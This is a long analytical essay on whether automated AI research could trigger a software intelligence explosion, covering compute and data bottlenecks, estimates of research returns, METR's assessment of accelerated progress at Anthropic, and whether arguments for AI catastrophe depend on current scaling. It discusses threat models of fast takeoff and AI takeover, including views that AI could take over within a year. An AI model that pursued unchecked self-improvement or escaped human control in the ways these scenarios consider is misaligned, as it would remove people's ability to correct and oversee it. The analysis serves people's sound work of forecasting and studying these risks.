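The equation treats research as if it depended only on labour, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1,000 useful experiments a day. A thousand researchers can each run one every day. If 20 million AI researchers share the same chips, each can run one about every 55 years. They could use the wait to choose their experiments carefully, but it is unclear how much that would help.

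In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. Their results range from easy replacement to almost none, depending on the assumptions. The most important assumption, as Chan and colleagues explain, is whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. They would let a company do more with each experiment, but they would also make its best models more advanced, and the experiments would have to keep up.

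Small experiments may be enough, because Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams predicted the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and a huge research workforce might improve on their methods. But some changes help only large models, so researchers who test them on small ones may discard them.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Agents can generate and check some of their own training problems, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that in the fast scenarios, AI also discovers a way to learn from as few examples as people need, which would be a new paradigm.

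### Algorithms that pay only at scale

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives two examples of algorithms that differ in how much their benefit depends on scale. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, helps small models a little and large models a lot. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 91 percent of the gains in pretraining efficiency to changes that help more at larger scales, such as the switch to Transformers.

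This could make the estimates of *r* unreliable, because they count some of the gains from bigger training runs as progress in algorithms. In a software intelligence explosion, there would be few extra chips for bigger runs.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enormously in that time. He illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. To measure the gain with fixed chips, the company would instead train a model with the new algorithms using only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms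 would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the real gain is 2.5-fold.

The correction would be smaller if the models were only a few months apart, but even a modest correction could move an estimate of *r* from above 1 to below it. In Davidson's example, the correction lowers growth from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Because gains compound, the two rates have to be compared by their logarithms, which makes the corrected rate about three-quarters of the original. An *r* of 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' averages, would then fall to about 1.06, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision would fall from 1.26 to 0.96. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, and he asks AI companies to publish the real ones. Until they do, the objection is a good reason to distrust any estimate only slightly above 1.

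### Do more agents find harder ideas?

For the loop to work, a larger workforce must also make more discoveries. Naam argues that running more AI agents in parallel mostly adds speed. A thousand agents can solve a thousand separate problems sooner, but they are not much better than a few agents at solving one very hard problem. He thinks the best evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more progress than the previous one. He also expects self-improvement to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, which are the hardest kind of problem.

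If he is right, the loop fades quickly. Suppose the pace of discovery rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 20 million researchers to 20 billion would then make discovery only about 40 percent faster. Running that many on the same chips would require software 1,000 times as efficient, and with β at 0.4, ideas would by then be about 16 times harder to find.

OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work at the same time for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As Naam points out, the number of agents doesn't show how much the last 9,000 added, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that running more agents helps.

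Naam's case depends heavily on how much AI research resembles a single hard problem. A company has thousands of smaller things to improve, from cleaning its data to the code that runs on its chips, and Naam agrees that agents can work through separate problems faster. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects AI research to follow the pattern of mathematics, where AI has used great persistence to make the many easy gains that people had left. A company could also use more efficient software to let each agent think for longer, or to run a larger model, instead of adding agents. Still, Naam is right that models of the loop assume a value for λ, and nobody has measured it for millions of AI researchers.

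A milder version of his objection may be correct even if his data on today's agents are not a good guide. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models a society can reach any rate of progress by using enough researchers at once, but in reality some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. The article still expects automated research to lead to an explosion, but it considers forecasts of the date incomplete because they leave out how quickly people and machines learn to use more researchers in parallel.

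### The time around the loop

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each round of improvement requires a new model, each round will take at least that long, however many researchers there are.

In the equation, improvement is continuous, and with *r* above 1 the software reaches infinite quality on a definite date. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 35 months. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. But real AI development goes in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He shows that this changes the mathematics, because a finite number of steps, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity. An asymptote requires infinitely many steps in a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero.

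The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers whose speed doubles after two years, the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total time approaches four years, however many doublings there are. If the steps instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters to whether progress becomes unlimited in a finite time. Adding the same small amount at each step is enough if the steps shorten fast enough, but squaring the software's quality at each step isn't enough if the steps stay the same length.

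Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring the generation time close to zero, since some minimum time has to pass before a system can make and use an improvement. He finds it more plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over from people and shortens each round of improvement, then settle at a steady but very high percentage rate, and finally level off as the software approaches some limit.

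This is only mildly reassuring, because a catastrophe doesn't require infinite growth. If each generation took three months and was ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year. The time each generation takes is a more serious problem for particular forecasts. In the calculation that ends with a year of progress in five weeks, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, much less than a training run takes now. Each new model would have to bring several doublings, or developers would have to keep improving a model without training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention improvements after pretraining as one way to do this, but say it is unclear how far it can go.

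### More researchers or better ones?

Even if all of this worked, the models would show only that a company could get far more AI work out of its chips. Ord points out that when *A* measures efficiency, the result is an "efficiency explosion" and not, strictly speaking, an intelligence explosion. A million copies of an average researcher might never have the ideas of a single brilliant researcher. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but nobody has properly modelled how that would go.

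*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* guesses that a million-fold gain in efficiency might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would end up with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The article expresses little confidence in its specific numbers, and the increase in capability, which matters most here, is the hardest to check.

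Tadepalli distinguishes progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. For example, if people still do a tenth of the work and take as long over it as before, research can't go more than ten times as fast. If capability alone improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the workforce doesn't grow.

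Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and both values have to be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates *r* for efficiency at 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both values were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. The evidence therefore fits either outcome, but Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect published estimates. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty.

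The capability figure seems too optimistic. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the task horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people, but METR chose those tasks to test AI rather than to represent an AI company's work. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that tasks that resist automation need not prevent an explosion if other tasks are automated fast enough, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will resist automation.

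An AI that became superhuman at AI research might remain much weaker at other things. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson, who argued in 2008 against a sudden takeoff, doubts that great ability in mathematics and coding makes it far easier to learn everything else. He thinks developers may have to put a lot of work into each field. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might not help AI excel at work that nobody can score cleanly.

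The usual answer is that a superhuman AI researcher could work out how to train AI for those fields too. That is plausible for skills that AI can practise on a computer, but less plausible for biology or dealing with governments, where the results would have to come from outside the data centre.

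## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

In 2026 the leading AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI does. AI could do a large share of the work without making research much more productive, and even a large productivity gain would not in itself amount to an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep getting faster even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

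AI can write most of a researcher's code and still raise the researcher's output only a little. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of the week writing code, AI writes 80 percent of that code, and checking AI's code takes half as long as writing it would have. The same work now takes 84 percent of a week, so the researcher gets about 19 percent more done. A gain in productivity may also speed up progress only temporarily, if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

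### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If people had kept writing as much as before and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5 percent. Claude's share of the code therefore doesn't show how much human work it replaced, and nobody may have bothered to write some of the extra code before.

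In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may overcount what Claude leads. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

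Choosing goals may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. Anthropic writes that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. The gap may be closing. When the company compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

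OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. It based this judgment on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

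### Does AI make researchers more productive?

The best-designed experiment on this is now old. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

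The trial had only sixteen participants, and developers who already know a project very well have less to gain from AI help. But it showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to distrust nearly all the survey evidence since.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed about 18 percent faster with AI, although the data were also consistent with no effect. Many developers kept some tasks out of the study because they were unwilling to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

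In May, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. The gain in speed tends to be larger than the gain in value because people often use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time that it was slowing down the developers in Becker's trial. The two studies covered different people doing different work, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than other groups did.

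Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its framing, small sample and coarse questions.

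Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. A simple economic model illustrates the argument. If coding contributes a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, which is doubtful. He notes that others at METR disagree.

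When researchers produce more, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor than their output. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need chips for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

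Researchers have also tested whether AI can do research without a human researcher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the original authors may have been hard on rivals to their own work. Still, the result fits Anthropic's description of a system that is strong at execution and weaker at judgment.

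### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of an AI laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

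The result depends partly on models the public can't use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7, and METR got a higher one by including newer, unreleased models. thezvi says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

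Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Mythos Preview was also a big jump, but Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that people made the key advances "without significant aid" from AI. For that reason, Anthropic didn't count the jump as a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, so its case for AI's influence depends mainly on what happened in 2026.

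The measurement could be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But if AI takes over more kinds of research, progress could speed up further. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these obstacles changed several times during the study.

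Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports the further objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses this, because researchers also need chips to run experiments and agents. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the apparent help from AI therefore also comes from having more chips.

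Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Before METR published, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to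 AI.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence means the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

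### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace doesn't show whether the acceleration can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to find out by examining how strong the software loop is now, while people still do much of the research. Earlier models of the loop considered what would happen once AI did all of it.

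They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and here there are three:

1. **Returns to research effort.** This is the *r* of those earlier models. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, so they set *r* at 1.
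2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so call it *x*.
3. **The effect of algorithms on capability.** A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.

The loop's strength is therefore 1 × *x* × 6.5, which exceeds 1 when *x* is more than about 0.15, meaning that each point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 percent.

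To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087), which puts the loop's strength at 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

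At that strength, an initial 10 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 5.5 percent, then 3 percent, and so on. The gains shrink, but together they total more than twice the first one. A loop well below the threshold can therefore still make progress much faster, so METR's doubling doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself.

The estimate of 0.56 is very uncertain. The fourfold gain is self-reported and concerns the work people do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also contributes a third of research output, a fourfold gain for researchers raises total output by only about 1.6-fold. On the other hand, *r* may be higher than 1. The table shows the loop's strength for the values of *r* given earlier.

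| Returns to research effort, *r* | Research productivity rose 4-fold | Research productivity rose 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1.39, from Chan and colleagues' averages | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The loop may already be just above the threshold or five times too weak. The second figure is close to Naam's September estimate of five to ten times too weak, which draws on the same model.

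According to Noahpinion's summary, the rest of Naam's case is that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability adds less speed than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. He also argued that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's report, published six weeks later, is good evidence against that last claim, at least for Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence against his main argument, because a feedback loop can speed up progress without being strong enough to sustain itself.

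An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Suppose productivity rose by a third over the first eight points and then tripled over the next eight. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 14 percent per point, nearly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

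Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. They expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. For example, if the code that runs a model uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed, and further progress has to come from elsewhere. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at anything hard to check.

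### What researchers believe, and who has the data

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

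The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Only 25 of the 182 researchers Field's team invited took part, and the team found ten of them through referrals and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviews also took place before most of the evidence from 2026 appeared. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models in-house once they could do AI research. That prediction has held up well, since the newest models that METR studied at Anthropic were unreleased.

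Some company leaders say that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Transformer quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thinks "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. They know more than outsiders, but they also have an interest in persuading investors that their technology is about to improve dramatically. McCandlish was more restrained after METR's report, saying that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

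Forecasters reacted strongly to the report. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. thezvi also expects very rapid progress, but thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility. Many of these forecasters are responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little to its evidence.

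Nearly all the evidence comes from the laboratories, and they choose what to release. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needed the company's data and permission to publish it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI models, which they need to estimate *x*. They ask companies to publish that share, along with the compute used to train recent models and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also suggest a randomized trial to measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

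## Does the case for catastrophe depend on current methods continuing to scale?

Some arguments for AI risk would collapse if larger models and automated research stopped producing better AI, and others would hardly change. To tell them apart, it helps to divide "superintelligence is coming" into four claims:

1. **Possible:** people could build AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.
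2. **Near:** they will build it within the next decade or two.
3. **Fast:** AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or a few years, leaving people little time to respond.
4. **Familiar:** it will come from systems like today's, meaning language models with further training.

Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. For example, they might think that superintelligence is a century away but that the transition to it will take only a week.

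Aschenbrenner's forecast and the "AI 2027" scenario rely on all four claims. Good's intelligence explosion relies on "possible" and "fast", and his argument doesn't depend on a particular date or method. Christiano's case for worrying about prosaic AI relies on "familiar", but he argued against "fast". Karnofsky's argument from numbers doesn't strictly require any of the four, because its AIs are only about as capable as people.

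If scaling stopped, the "familiar" claim would be hard to defend, and the "near" claim would lose its best evidence. The "possible" claim would be unaffected, because brains show that matter can be arranged to think at the human level, and no known law of physics makes that level a maximum. But possibility alone is a weak reason for alarm, since people can do little today about a machine that might be built in 2400. The case for alarm therefore depends a lot on how much of the "near" and "fast" claims would still hold.

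| What happens | Possible | Near | Fast | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling keeps working | Yes | Likely | Only if AI also speeds up AI research | Yes |
| Scaling slows, but AI automates AI research | Yes | Plausible | If returns to research effort stay above 1 and chips don't hold it back | At first, though AI might design very different successors |
| Progress stops at about human level | Yes, but nobody knows how to get there | No | No | Only for human-level AI |
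| A new method replaces language models | Yes | Depends on when someone finds it | Disputed | No |

### Minds that people grow without understanding them

The best-known recent case for catastrophe is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". On the book's website, in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they are warning about superintelligence, not language models in particular, and that they discuss language models because that is the approach that currently works. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, they say it isn't clear whether any real obstacles remain.

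The case for catastrophe depends on people growing AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts a network until it mostly works, and *Why does gradient descent matter?* stresses that no engineer chose the resulting solution. If people don't know how the AI works, they don't know what aims it acquired during training either. This would be true of any large network trained to succeed at difficult tasks.

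The argument would still apply if another kind of trained network replaced language models, but it wouldn't apply to every new method. If engineers could write down an AI's goals and check that it had them, as Yudkowsky once hoped to do with a seed AI, the central step of the book's argument would fail. This counts in the book's favour, since it identifies a condition that could turn out to be false.

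The book says little about dates, but its argument relies heavily on AI improving quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one try at controlling the first AI that could kill everyone. Kraus suspects they assume a sharp jump in ability, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. In a review quoted by *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier objects that people will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. The forum comment *You aren't really engaging with the evidence* also connects the classical single-chance claim to a sharp discontinuity.

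Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could defeat humanity. This is true even if progress is smooth, because some model has to be the first that could do so. But if smooth progress makes that model only slightly more capable than one that thousands of people have studied for a year, they will already know a good deal about it. A stop in scaling would therefore weaken the book's case mainly by making fast progress less likely.

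### Would it help if LeCun and Marcus were right?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and real planning that intelligence requires. He once supported this view with a formula. If a model has probability *e* of going wrong at each token, its chance of staying right for *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000.

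LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that no mistake can be undone. Reasoning models regularly write thousands of tokens and still get the right answer because they notice and correct their mistakes, so one of his simplest arguments no longer holds. His other objections don't depend on the formula, and proving theorems is a poor test of whether a system understands the physical world.

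Marcus thinks neural networks generalize badly beyond their training data, and that reliable AI must combine them with explicit symbols and rules. He has pointed out that models now get some of their best results by running code, which he counts as a step toward that combination. The Lean proof checker is another hand-built symbolic tool that makes a neural network more useful. If Marcus is right, the "new method" may arrive as a series of additions to language models, with no clear point at which the old method ended.

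Neither Yann LeCun nor Gary Marcus thinks human-level AI is impossible, so their technical arguments are only reasons to expect it later. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning without being language models, and Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

A ten-year delay could be very valuable if safety research in that time cut the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe from, say, 10 percent to 5. But the research has to apply to whatever people eventually build. LeCun has proposed AI that uses an internal model of the world to plan how to meet its objectives, with built-in guardrails. That is closer than a chatbot to the kind of machine Bostrom worried about. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, objected in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how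 to write objectives that would keep such a system safe.

LeCun's lack of alarm thus also depends on the claim that people will be able to control the systems that replace language models. His criticisms of language models don't support that claim. Marcus shares many of those criticisms and still signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models.

### How long would a new method take?

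Alexander accepts the sceptics' premise for the sake of argument and asks how big a breakthrough they have in mind. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait is typically about as long as the time already passed. In its usual mathematical form, if the last comparable breakthrough was *T* years ago, the chance of another within *x* years is *x*/(*x* + *T*).

Transformers appeared in 2017, nine years before his essay, so the chance of an equally big advance within three years is 3/(3 + 9), or 25 percent. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of an advance as big as deep learning within about five years. He notes that people who believe in language models expect to wait about that long anyway.

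Alexander also gives the middle estimates, nine and sixteen years, but not the 75 percent dates, which follow from the same formula. The table includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, because it is on his list of landmarks.

| A breakthrough as big as | Years since | 25 percent chance within | 50 percent | 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
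| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

His conclusion holds for the first two rows. Nobody who thinks AGI needs one more idea on the scale of the Transformer can be confident that it is decades away. But the formula is equally consistent with a wait of 30 years, and its answer depends heavily on the size of the missing idea. Alexander would reject the last row, because the brain is a neural network and he expects AGI to be one too. The formula estimates only when a big advance will come, not whether that advance will be enough for AGI. If only half of such advances would be enough, the 25 percent falls to about 13 percent.

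Alexander also has an argument that doesn't use Lindy's Law. He thinks AI companies aren't looking very hard for new methods because the old one still works. If it stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then "scaling will continue from wherever it left off", because they would already own the chips.

Something like this happened after GPT-4, when OpenAI's base models hardly improved for almost three years and reasoning models kept progress going. But Alexander's list contains a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, and funders lost interest in AI research for long periods. Today's companies have far more researchers and computing power than anyone had then, but their investors expect growth and might stop funding the search for new methods if progress stalled for long.

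Some people who expect current methods to fall short aren't much reassured by that. According to *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Yudkowsky doubted that existing methods would scale all the way, but thought the money flowing into AI might produce one that would. *A Bear Case*, a 2025 forum post, expects AI to keep progressing, but not that any of the known ways to improve it will lead to AGI. The natural question for its author is Alexander's, about how soon the next idea will come.

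### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

Alexander expects a new method to continue progress at about the same pace. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the change will be much more abrupt. He thinks language models will never be able to do things like found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He expects that someone will eventually discover how the brain learns, and that this will lead to superintelligence that needs very little computing power and arrives with almost no warning.

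His main evidence is the human cortex, which is made up of roughly 100 million similar units. One basic design learns to see, talk and do engineering, and the instructions for it fit in a fairly small genome. Evolution shaped that design on the savannah, yet people with the same brains later built rockets. So there is at least one very powerful learning method that nobody yet knows how to program.

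Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because this method wouldn't begin by imitating people. Language models became useful early by copying human text. A brain-like system would start from almost nothing, as AlphaZero did, and would look unimpressive until it had worked its way up to human-level understanding. By then most of the difficult research would be over, and more training would take it past people. Some of his guesses are startling:

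- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in "AI 2027".
- It will take at most about two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run covers the whole distance.
- Training will need less than a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. For GPT-4, a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100 chips could perform in about two months.
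- The new method will probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.

If the compute figure is right, tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence, and governments couldn't prevent it by watching the big data centres. In Bostrom's terms, people who expect language models to cause an intelligence explosion think that recalcitrance is high but that AI will supply enough optimization power to overcome it. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right method, so his argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

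The cortex is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that the first working version will be nearly complete. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people will first have a worse version of the new method, which they will run on huge clusters and combine with language models. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

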